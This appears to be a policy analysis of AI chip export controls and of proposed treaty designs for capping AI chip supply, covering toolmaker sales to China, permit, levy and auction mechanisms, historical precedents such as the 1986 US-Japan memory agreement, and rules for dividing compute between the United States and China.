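The committee rightly concluded that the controls had put American companies at a disadvantage, but most of the $2.8 billion can't be business that those companies lost. Some sales count as new sales to restricted firms only because Washington added existing customers to its lists during those two years, such as YMTC, a large Chinese memory maker that joined the Entity List in December 2022. The committee also acknowledges that ASML has no American competitor in lithography. Only Tokyo Electron could have taken many sales from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, and the share of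 its Chinese revenue that came from restricted firms fell from 24.6% in 2023 to 21.3% in 2024.

The difference between American and foreign firms almost disappears if we count all sales to companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025, including sales made before the restrictions. Two of the American toolmakers earned 20% of their worldwide revenue from those companies in 2024, and ASML and Tokyo Electron together earned 19%. The Americans had been selling to Chinese chipmakers that were not yet on a list. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to restricted firms fell by about $900 million, while its sales to firms that Washington restricted later rose by more than $2 billion. The committee doesn't claim that Lam broke any law. Restricting named buyers seems to have changed which Chinese factories bought American tools much more than it changed how many tools China bought.

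Being on the list did not stop all sales. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The Commerce Department approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision.

### China's share of toolmakers' sales

China bought far more from the five toolmakers after October 2022 than before. Its spending rose by 66% between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion, and its share of their combined revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. Most of the equipment was not advanced enough to fall under the countrywide ban. American lawmakers also accused China of stockpiling, which would make sense if its chipmakers expected tighter rules.

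The table shows China's share of each company's revenue by financial year. The 2024 figures for ASML and Tokyo Electron come from the House committee, as reported in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The other figures for 2024 and 2025, and the forecasts, come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. Lam's most recent figure comes from EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). The companies' financial years end in different months, so the figures in a column don't all cover the same period.

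| Company | Home | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | 36% | 29% | about 20% (forecast) |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 44% | over 40% | about 35% (forecast) |
| Applied Materials | United States | 37% | 30% | – |
| Lam Research | United States | 42% | 34% | 35% (July to September) |
| KLA | United States | 43% | 33% | – |

If the gap between national rules had moved a lot of business, the share of revenue from China should have fallen much faster at the American companies than at the others. In 2025 it fell by 7 to 10 percentage points at the American companies and by 7 at ASML. It fell by less than 4 at Tokyo Electron, which fits the idea that Tokyo Electron picked up some sales that American companies lost, but one company in one year is weak evidence. Quarterly figures are even less reliable. China provided 43% of Lam's revenue in the quarter to September 2025,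 26% in the quarter to June 2026 and 35% in the next.

China's share of Lam's revenue fell by 8 percentage points in 2025 because the company's sales in other countries grew. Its sales in China hardly changed, from about $6.3 billion in 2024, as implied by the House committee's figures, to $6.2 billion in 2025. Trade statistics can understate American toolmakers' sales in China because the companies make many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia. Direct shipments of chipmaking tools from the United States to China fell by 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, but the three American companies reported $19 billion of Chinese revenue that year.

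Applied Materials' finance chief told investors that the controls were equivalent to losing about 10% of the Chinese market in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. A company that dislikes a rule may overstate the cost, but this estimate is at least an attempt to compare actual sales with what the company could have sold without the controls. China's share of the company's revenue doesn't show that difference.

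### The right to service installed machines

A chipmaking machine needs spare parts and visits from trained engineers for as long as it runs. American rules forbid Americans to service machines at restricted Chinese factories that make advanced chips, unless the Commerce Department grants a licence. When the House Select Committee on the CCP reported, no allied government had adopted a comparable ban on all tools and services for those factories. A factory manager therefore had a reason to choose a Japanese etching machine over an American one, even if Washington would have allowed the American sale.

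ASML was expanding a repair centre in Beijing, according to news reports that the committee cites. It had also applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. Washington had approved none of the applications the committee saw, but most ASML exports to China come from the Netherlands and don't need American approval. The value of this freedom is hard to estimate because the companies' figures for China combine machines, parts and servicing. The advantage may be temporary, since the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on servicing.

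### Nvidia's lost sales

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had almost no data-centre sales left in China. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told investors that large orders had "never materialised" and blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*. The licences for the H200 brought some business back. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt.

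The American controls are only one cause of this loss. Washington refused to let Nvidia sell its better Blackwell chips but permitted the H200, and Bessent blamed China's own chip programme for the lack of orders. Nvidia might have sold little in 2026 even under looser American rules. Or it might have kept more customers if the earlier controls had given Beijing less reason to replace it. We can't tell from sales figures which is right.

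So far Nvidia has been able to do without China. Its revenue for the third quarter of fiscal 2027 was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and it forecast $130 billion for the next quarter without any sales of data-centre processors to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied had trouble replacing their Chinese customers, whereas Nvidia had buyers waiting for almost everything it could make. A government deciding whether to support a treaty would want to know how long its firms could rely on such a shortage of chips.

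Huang worried mainly about the longer term. He said the United States had to "win the support of every developer", including those in China. In April 2026 he repeated that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States, as People News reported in *黃仁勳剛下台輝達就變了 克瑞斯證實Hopper晶片停止向中國出貨*. Programmers who learn to write software for Huawei's chips may keep using them, and Huawei could then sell the chips abroad with that software. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, and record sales during a shortage are not evidence for or against it.

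### Huawei, SMIC and the Chinese toolmakers

Huawei has won many of the customers that Nvidia lost, but it has struggled to make enough chips for them. The House committee collected several estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei would make in 2025. The US government estimated no more than 200,000. Press reports put output at the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's most powerful model at the time. One analysis put the figure as high as 800,000 because Huawei had a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, but projected a fall to around 300,000 in 2026 if China still could not make enough memory itself. American companies were expected to install over 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Even the highest estimate for Huawei is less than 6% of that, and many of those 14 million chips were Blackwell models with two to four times the performance of a 910C.

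SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has been able to add only limited capacity for advanced chips since Washington put it on the Entity List in 2020. It depends on ASML's older immersion lithography machines, and Chinese factories bought as many of these as they could. China bought 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022 and 70% of those it sold in 2024.

Chinese toolmakers have grown much faster. Chinese-made machines accounted for about 35% of the equipment installed at factories in China in 2025, up from about 25% in 2024 (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Their share of Chinese factories' spending on new equipment was only 23% (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*), which suggests that they tend to be the cheaper machines. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, rose from eighth place in world sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025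 in a ranking based partly on estimates (ECNS, 2026, *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*).

Growth among Chinese makers of chipmaking tools is uneven. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that Chinese firms had 10.2% of the 2025 world market for tools that etch and clean wafers and 9.8% for tools that deposit thin films, but only 0.2% for lithography tools. Chinese firms lost market share in every major type of equipment for assembling, testing and packaging chips.

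Higher sales have not brought higher margins. AMEC, which makes etching tools, increased its revenue by 36.6% in 2025, but its gross margin fell by 1.9 percentage points to 39.2%. The gross margin of ACM Research, which does most of its business through a subsidiary in Shanghai, fell by 5.7 points. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham & Co. quoted by Tom's Hardware, attributes the lower margins to Chinese toolmakers undercutting each other for business that foreign suppliers used to have. Dozens of firms now sell very similar machines, and the industry expects mergers, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026). The controls opened up a market for Chinese toolmakers, but competition among them passed a good part of the benefit to the factories that bought their machines.

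### Did the controls help Huawei or hold it back?

Nvidia and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argue that the controls strengthened Huawei and hurt American companies. Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that the controls are why Huawei's chips remain weaker than Nvidia's.

Part of the House committee's account supports the first view, even though the committee favours neither Huawei nor looser controls. It reports that Huawei has invested in more than 60 Chinese semiconductor companies since 2019, the year Washington listed it, and that Huawei's scramble for chips helped make it the natural leader of China's effort to produce them domestically. Crosignani and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Han and two co-authors, which found that American controls pushed Chinese firms towards innovation that relied less on American technology.

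But Beijing was already pursuing that goal before the controls. In 2015 it set targets for domestic immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Before the October 2022 rules, it had put an estimated $125 billion into the industry through two rounds of a national chip fund and other state funding. The controls may still have sped up this effort by giving Chinese chipmakers that had preferred foreign tools a reason to try domestic ones.

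The evidence for Allen's view is that Huawei lacks what the export controls keep from it. Without the controls, Huawei could have TSMC make its processors and buy its memory from South Korea, as Nvidia does. However, the controls have not produced a permanent lead, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to. It points out that Chinese firms already make an older generation of high-bandwidth memory and can rent advanced chips abroad, and that past export controls rarely stopped technology from spreading for long. EUV lithography is an exception so far, because China has gone years without access to ASML's machines and still has no commercial machine of its own.

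Both sides also cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models became famous in early 2025. It trained them on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the American rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Critics of the controls say, perhaps rightly, that DeepSeek's engineers learned to get more from each chip because chips were scarce. DeepSeek showed how much a Chinese company could do with somewhat weaker American chips, but its success is poor evidence that Chinese chips could replace them.

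The two views are compatible because they concern different rules. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on lithography machines and memory limits how many good chips Huawei can supply to them. The chip ban alone would have helped Huawei. If only tools and memory had been banned, Chinese AI companies would have kept buying from Nvidia, and Huawei would have been short of both tools and customers. This is a reason for a treaty that bans sales to non-parties to restrict tools and memory at least as strictly as finished chips. Otherwise a non-party with its own chip industry could use the treaty to build it up.

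The two camps also disagree about what the controls are for. ITIF and Nvidia judge them largely by how American companies fare against Chinese ones, and Allen by how much computing power China can get. If Huawei sells every chip it can make but can make only a few, the controls have failed by ITIF and Nvidia's standard but succeeded by Allen's.

### Separating the controls from the AI boom

Suppliers' profits have soared since 2022. Nvidia's quarterly profit, for example, rose from $31.9 billion to $65.3 billion in a year. Companies around the world began spending enormous sums on AI data centres in the same period, and by 2026 there was a severe shortage of memory. Demand from buyers outside China is a simpler explanation for the profits than the export controls, since it would have raised them even without the controls.

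The boom can also hide losses. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was about $59 billion higher than a year earlier. If the controls had cost it $10 billion of sales in that quarter, its results would still have set a record.

Memory makers' profits are even less useful as evidence of the controls' effects. Every additional Nvidia processor needs high-bandwidth memory, so SK Hynix and Samsung benefit whenever Nvidia sells more, wherever the buyers are. Makers also design and test this memory for a particular processor, so a customer cannot quickly switch suppliers (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Nvidia posts 14th straight record quarter a week after Huang's exit*). The shortage would have let the three memory makers raise prices even without export controls.

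The boom also complicates the evidence on toolmakers. When they sell more tools to Taiwan and South Korea, China's share of their revenue falls, which makes the controls look more effective than they are. Foreign tools have also become harder to get, so Chinese chipmakers turn to domestic suppliers for reasons unrelated to American policy. The rise of Chinese tools can therefore be attributed to both the controls and the shortage.

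If Chinese factories stockpiled machines because they expected a ban, the controls increased foreign toolmakers' sales in 2023 and 2024 and reduced them later. ASML has called its recent Chinese sales abnormally high. In that case, a study comparing 2022 with 2024 would find that the controls had helped ASML, and one comparing 2024 with 2026 would exaggerate the harm. A treaty that took years to negotiate would give buyers even more time to stock up.

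An analyst can deal with some of these problems by comparing products that faced the same boom under different rules. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's most advanced immersion machines, and Chinese orders for two of the models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero the following year. Orders for the slightly older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese factories could still buy, nearly tripled. General demand for chips can't explain why orders for similar machines moved in opposite directions. The restriction stopped the sales it covered, but Chinese factories bought the next best machine instead, so ASML probably lost much less than its sales of the restricted models would suggest. Companies don't normally publish sales by customer and by machine, so the House committee had to ask the toolmakers for them. Governments that want to know who is gaining from a treaty would need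 the right to request the same figures.

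## Choosing the form of the limit and who keeps the extra profit

In the worked example, a cap of 7 million chips a year raises the price of a chip from $20,000 to $32,000. The price depends only on how many chips are on sale, so buyers pay $32,000 however governments enforce the cap. A chip costs $10,000 to make, and the form of the limit determines who gets the other $22,000, which adds up to $154 billion a year across all 7 million chips.

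### Four ways to reach 7 million chips

Governments could require a permit for each chip and give the permits to makers for free, in proportion to their past output. The makers would then keep the whole $154 billion.

A levy of $12,000 on each chip sold under the cap would take away what chipmakers gain from the higher price. They would still earn $10,000 a chip, but on 7 million chips instead of 10 million, so their profit would drop to $70 billion. Governments would collect the $84 billion of scarcity profit.

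An auction of the permits could raise more. A maker that can earn $22,000 with a permit will pay up to that much for it, so if bidders compete hard enough, the auction raises $154 billion and the makers only cover their production costs. Real bidders would probably pay less. Designers also have to recover research costs, and if those were $5,000 a chip, nobody would bid above $17,000 and the auction would raise at most $119 billion. With only four bidders, each might also guess that the others would stop at $12,000. The makers would then keep their old margin, and the auction would raise no more than the levy. A minimum bid would help if the auctioneer knew the makers' costs well enough to set it.

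The remaining option is to restrict how owners use their chips without limiting sales. Suppose that, at any price, buyers want 30% of their chips for very large training runs, and a treaty forbids those runs. Unlike the earlier example of a training limit, which lowered what every buyer would pay, this one removes some buyers and leaves the others' demand unchanged. Demand falls by 30%, and the four makers sell 7 million chips at the old price of $20,000. They earn $70 billion, as they do under the levy, but there is no scarcity profit because the remaining buyers can buy all the chips they want at that price.

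Those remaining buyers lose nothing, but the developers of the largest models lose all the benefit they got from their chips, $60 billion in this example. With the makers' loss added, the ban costs $90 billion a year, against $48 billion for the cap. The ban costs more because it stops large training runs however valuable they are, while a cap cuts the uses that buyers value least. If a treaty licensed a few large runs instead of forbidding them all, the licences would be scarce, and the AI developers that held them would earn the extra profit.

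All the limits in this table cut sales to 7 million chips a year. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Form of limit | Makers' profit | Government revenue | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (10 million chips) | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Cap with free permits | 154 | 0 | 98 |
| Cap with a $12,000 levy | 70 | 84 | 98 |
| Cap with a fully competitive auction | 0 | 154 | 98 |
| Ban on large training runs | 70 | 0 | 140 |

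It also matters which government collects the levy. In the earlier case, one country is home to all the makers and buys 60% of the chips. If it collects the levy at its factories, it is $7 billion a year worse off overall, the same as with free permits, because the money only moves from its companies to its treasury. The rest of the world still loses $41 billion. If each country instead collects the levy on the chips it buys, the rest of the world receives about $34 billion and its loss shrinks to $7 billion, while the makers' country loses $41 billion. A country that imports all its chips should therefore care more about where the levy is collected than about whether the limit uses a levy or free permits.

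### How each form can fail

Free permits are the easiest form to run because inspectors only have to count the chips leaving a small number of factories, and no money changes hands. But if makers learn in advance that their output in a reference year will determine their share of permits, they have a reason to overproduce that year. If a maker with a quarter of the market produced one extra chip, it would receive about half a permit more, worth roughly $11,500. The chip costs $10,000 to make, so the maker would profit even if it never sold the chip. Drafters can prevent this by choosing a reference year that ended before anyone proposed a treaty.

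They also have to specify whose output counts. The example refers to "makers", which could mean Nvidia, which designs chips, or TSMC, which fabricates them. If TSMC received the permits, it could charge Nvidia for using them, and much of the scarcity profit would move from California to Taiwan.

A new firm has no past output, so it gets no free permits and has to buy them from the companies it hopes to compete with. Those companies might refuse to sell, even to a firm that could make an equally good chip for $8,000 and could therefore pay up to $24,000 for a permit, because keeping a competitor out may be worth more to them than the money. Drafters could reserve some permits for new firms, or let the free permits expire after a few years.

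A levy treats new and old firms alike, but nobody knows in advance how many chips a given levy will stop. If the four makers choose their output independently, as in the worked example, a $12,000 levy without a cap leaves sales at 7.6 million chips, and cutting them to 7 million takes a $15,000 levy. If demand then grows to the higher level in the freeze example, the same $15,000 levy allows sales of 11 million, provided the makers have the factories. In such a fast-growing market, a levy alone is a poor way for a treaty to limit the number of chips. It works better on top of a cap, though governments would still have to decide who may make the 7 million chips.

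A government could also collect the levy and return it to its own chipmakers as research grants. Chip inspectors would have trouble spotting such a refund in a national budget, because their skill is in counting chips.

In an auction, new firms can bid on the same terms as everyone else, but they need a lot of cash. A firm buying permits for 250,000 chips at $22,000 each would have to pay $5.5 billion before it had sold anything. Letting winners pay as they sell their chips would make it easier for new firms to enter. A rich firm might also buy permits just to keep them from competitors. A maker that won all 7 million would use only 6.25 million of them, like the single maker in the earlier example. Limiting each firm's share and returning unused permits to the next auction would make it harder to hoard permits.

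A use limit creates no barrier to new chipmakers, but it is by far the hardest of the four to enforce. Inspectors would have to work in data centres all over the world instead of a few factories. Chips would also keep accumulating, so a government that left the treaty could use its whole stock for a forbidden training run within days or weeks, whereas under a cap it would first need to make or buy more chips.

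### Memory chips after 1986

Governments have raised chip prices by agreement once before. In the mid-1980s, American firms accused Japanese competitors of selling memory chips below cost, which trade law calls dumping, and Japan faced heavy duties. It avoided them by signing a semiconductor agreement with the United States in September 1986. The US Commerce Department would set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs. Japan's government promised to "monitor costs and prices" of exports (*Japan US Semiconductor Agreement*, republished by The Wire China, 2024).

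The agreement set prices and did not mention an output cap. But *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) explains that Japan's trade ministry, MITI, could raise export prices only by getting Japanese companies to sell less. In February 1987 MITI recommended a 10% cut in production. Companies evaded its controls at first, and cheap chips reached the United States through other countries. The boot of a car could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 a chip made it profitable to drive them in from Canada or Mexico. Companies complied after April 1987, when President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools.

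Memory chips usually get much cheaper after their launch, but the price of the 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm 1993) reports that prices for immediate delivery roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988. Japanese companies had made 82% of the world's 256-kilobit chips and 99% of the newer 1-megabit chips in 1986. They kept the extra revenue from the higher prices because neither government charged a levy or sold permits. Market analysts cited by Irwin estimated that these companies made a profit of $1.2 billion on 1-megabit chips in 1988.

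American firms had asked for the agreement, but foreign firms gained more from it. By one rough calculation in Irwin's paper, American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) points out that the price floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign rivals. Higher prices also helped the South Korean firms Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which the agreement did not cover, enter the market sooner.

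We cannot credit the agreement with the whole $1.2 billion. Demand for computers was surging, and Flamm gives three possible explanations for the shortage: makers may have misjudged demand and their own factories' yields, followed MITI's guidance on output and investment, or deliberately exploited their market power. The official price floors did not hold up American contract prices from late 1987 to late 1989, because those prices were well above the floors.

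The same agreement also set price floors for a second type of memory chip, the EPROM, but EPROM prices did not soar. Irwin attributes this to American makers having stayed in the EPROM market, which left Japanese firms with a much smaller share and less power over prices. AI chips are closer to the first case, since most of them are made in one company's factories.

### Free permits in the European carbon market

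Large factories and power stations in the European Union need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. For years, governments gave most industrial firms their permits free, partly to keep them from moving production to countries without a carbon price. In 2021, CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS* estimated that 15 polluting sectors in 19 countries had gained between €30 billion and just over €50 billion from the system between 2008 and 2019. Steelmakers gained the most, €11.9 billion to €16.1 billion, followed by cement makers with €7.1 billion to €10.3 billion.

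Most of the gain came from firms charging customers for permits the firms had got for free. A steelmaker that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it, so it counts the permit as a cost when it sets its prices. In the chip example, a maker with a free permit worth $22,000 would not sell a chip for less than $32,000, because below that price it would earn more by selling the permit than by using it.

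Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Leakage* (2021) breaks down the upper estimate of €50.7 billion. Higher prices to customers account for €46.1 billion, cheap foreign carbon credits for €3.0 billion, and surplus free permits for only €1.6 billion. Polish companies as a group were €198 million short of permits but still gained almost €2.4 billion overall. A treaty that gave chipmakers fewer free permits than they asked for could still make them richer.

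Carbon Market Watch, which commissioned the CE Delft study, campaigns against free permits. The study also had to estimate what steel would have cost without a carbon price, since nobody can observe that directly. The Brussels think tank Bruegel quotes a somewhat lower range, €26 billion to €46 billion. Even the low figures are large for a scheme whose designers worried it would hurt industry. European steelmakers had to compete with imports, which limited how much they could charge. If every supplier country joined a chip treaty, chipmakers would face much less outside competition and could probably charge more.

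### Washington's share of Nvidia's China sales

The nearest thing to a levy on AI chips is a US deal from August 2025, in which the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell China two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308, in return for 15% of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reported disbelief among legal experts. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. It is unclear whether either company paid any of the 15%.

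The administration structured the H200 deal differently, around a tax on imports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The chips therefore went from Taiwan to the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff on them, and then to China. The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports for national security. Because it taxes imports, it avoids at least the wording of the constitutional ban.

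The tariff seems to have raised little. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales to China were below 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July, or less than $1 billion, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). Even adding the $2.4 billion of sales in the next quarter, before Nvidia stopped shipping, a 25% tariff would have raised about $850 million at most.

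That is an estimate, because press accounts of the halt give Nvidia's sales but not the tariff receipts. The receipts may have been smaller if customs officers valued the chips below their final price. They could also have been larger, because H200s still waiting to enter mainland China may already have incurred the tariff if they had come through the United States. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter in November.

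Beijing had as much influence over the revenue as Washington did, because a levy raises nothing on chips that the buyer's government turns away. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing approved imports one buyer at a time and required Chinese companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland.

Chatham House objected to the deals on principle, arguing that if a chip is too dangerous to sell, a 15% payment does not make it safer, and that other companies might now expect to pay their way out of security rules. It also expected Washington to have more trouble persuading the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to give up sales of their own. Mario Morales of the research firm IDC agreed in Gordon (2025), *Nvidia and AMD’s ‘special treatment’ from Trump*, saying the deal showed that national security "is not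 really the issue". The historian Chris Miller told Gordon that he still expected the countries involved to hesitate before breaking up the existing controls.

A government that earns money from chip sales may loosen a rule to earn more. Washington's record since then is mixed. It kept refusing to license Blackwell chips, even though those sales would have earned it far more, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules on renting. But $850 million is a small incentive for the US government, and a treaty could create a much larger one.

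How much a finance ministry is tempted to loosen the cap depends on the form of the limit. Under a fixed levy of $12,000, it earns another $12,000 from every additional chip that makers are willing to sell, so it always has a reason to favour a looser cap. In an auction, issuing more permits lowers their price, so loosening the cap can reduce revenue. In the worked example, raising the cap from 7 million to 8 million would cut the most an auction could raise from $154 billion to $144 billion. Under a strict cap of 4 million, though, the auction raises at most $136 billion, and loosening the cap to 6.25 million would add $20 billion. People who want a very strict cap therefore have the most to fear from a treasury that depends on the proceeds. They could ask for a treaty that gives the decision on the cap to a body with no claim on the money, or that sends the revenue to a common fund for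 the countries that lose.

### Keeping a cap from becoming a cartel

If the four makers in the example agreed to make only 7 million chips, they would earn the same $154 billion as under a cap with free permits, but they would be breaking the law. Competition authorities treat an agreement to cut output like an agreement to fix prices, because both raise the price. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly forbids agreements to limit production.

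A government's involvement does not automatically make such cuts legal. In early 1982, under pressure from Washington over low prices, MITI advised Japanese memory makers to hold back exports, and American prices suddenly doubled. A few months later, the US Justice Department began investigating whether the companies had formed a cartel. A spokesman for one company asked, "Cartel or dumping, which is it?" in a press report that Flamm quotes. The investigation faded in 1983, when a shortage pushed prices in Japan up to American levels.

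American and European courts generally excuse companies for conduct that a government legally compelled, but not for conduct that it merely encouraged. Irwin notes that MITI had no statutory power to order production cuts, although it could delay a stubborn company's export licences. To avoid leaving chip makers legally exposed in the same way, each treaty member needs a law under which the government sets the total and each firm's permits, with penalties for exceeding them. The law should exempt only a firm's compliance with its own permit from competition rules. It should expressly bar makers from agreeing on prices, dividing up customers or deciding together to leave permits unused.

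Collusion to leave permits unused matters most when the cap is loose. Under a cap of 9 million chips, the four makers earn $126 billion if they use all their permits and $156 billion if they secretly agree to make only 6.25 million. Under a cap of 7 million, the same agreement would gain them only $2 billion. Regulators would need to watch for unused permits and ask each firm to explain them.

To enforce a cap, inspectors need to know what every factory makes and can make, but makers would need the same figures to run a cartel. After the 1986 agreement, MITI collected detailed data on production, exports and prices. It stepped back from open control of the market by 1989, but prices stayed high while demand weakened, and the large Japanese makers cut output at about the same time. Someone who had attended informal meetings of their managers, with no officials present, told Flamm that each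 company had printouts of the others' output and capacity for every product. This is one anonymous account, but it fits the pattern of the cuts. A treaty should have makers report to the regulator alone, and the regulator should publish only totals, after a delay. If makers can trade permits, they should do so through an exchange that hides who is buying.

The treaty should also avoid minimum prices. A cap on chips already limits the danger, so a price floor would only protect chipmakers from price competition. Minimum prices could also break trade law. The European Community complained about the 1986 agreement, and in 1988 a panel under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, found that Japan's monitoring of export prices to other countries broke the ban on export restrictions. A cap on all chips, wherever they go, is probably less open to that objection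 than an export limit, but drafters should still invoke the GATT's national security exception or obtain a waiver.

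## Dividing the permitted chips among countries

The worked examples so far let the permitted chips go to whoever would pay the most for them. American companies have the most money to spend on chips, so the United States would probably extend its lead every year. A treaty could instead give each country an allowance, but the drafters would have to agree on a rule for setting it. Some possible rules depend heavily on how much compute each country already has, which nobody knows precisely.

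### Compute by country in late 2026

Analysts usually measure a country's compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This method ignores differences in memory and networking, which also affect how much useful work a chip can do.

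In October 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, estimated that the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents and China had about 1 million. He estimated that Chinese companies could use almost another million remotely, in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. But he described the first million as Chinese-designed chips, so that figure seems to leave out the Nvidia chips that China bought legally or smuggled in.

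Other estimates for China are higher. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. If the American 72% is 30 million, China's 10% is about 4 million. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, or roughly a fifth of China's compute, which implies a total near 6 million.

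| Estimate | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, October 2026, Chinese-designed chips in China | over 30 million | about 1 million | 30 to 1 |
| The same, with chips rented abroad | over 30 million | almost 2 million | 15 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, share of compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, total implied by the rented share | over 30 million (October) | about 6 million | 5 to 1 |

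The uncertainty is even wider than the table suggests. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated China's stock at 2.8 million, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do and the assumption that 20% of the country's chips were working at any given moment. The author thought anything from 10 to 30% was plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only systems that researchers have verified.

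Counting chips instead of compute makes the American lead look much smaller. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. China's chips are slower on average, so a treaty that allotted chips by number would let China match the American chip count before it matched American computing power. Any country could also gain computing power without exceeding its allotment by replacing slow chips with fast ones.

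### Four rules for dividing a limit

A treaty that freezes existing stocks would let each country replace old chips but not add to its total. With ChinaTalk's October figures of 30 million and 1 million as the starting point, the ratio would stay at 30 to 1 for as long as the treaty lasted.

Suppose each country may instead add 2 million H100-equivalents a year. After five years the United States has 40 million and China has 11 million, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. After ten years the ratio is 2.4 to 1, but the gap is still 29 million because both countries have added the same number.

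Under a fixed ratio of 5 to 1, China could expand its stock to 6 million chips while the United States stayed at 30 million. If the treaty later let both countries double their stocks, the ratio would stay the same but the gap would grow from 24 million to 48 million. A government that cares about how many AI systems its rival can run at once may worry more about the gap than the ratio.

The last rule sets a date by which the two countries must have equal amounts. If the date is ten years away and the United States stays at 30 million, China adds 2.9 million a year and has about half as much as the United States after five years. Negotiators could also let the United States' total fall so that the two countries become equal at a lower level, which would require fewer new chips.

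The table shows each country's stock after five years, in millions of H100-equivalents, for the lowest and highest estimates of China's present stock.

| Rule | If China starts with 1 million | If China starts with 6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 30 and 1 (30 to 1) | 30 and 6 (5 to 1) |
| Equal additions of 2 million a year | 40 and 11 (3.6 to 1) | 40 and 16 (2.5 to 1) |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 1 | 30 and 6 (5 to 1) | 30 and 6 (5 to 1) |
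| Equal stocks after ten years | 30 and 15.5 (1.9 to 1) | 30 and 18 (1.7 to 1) |

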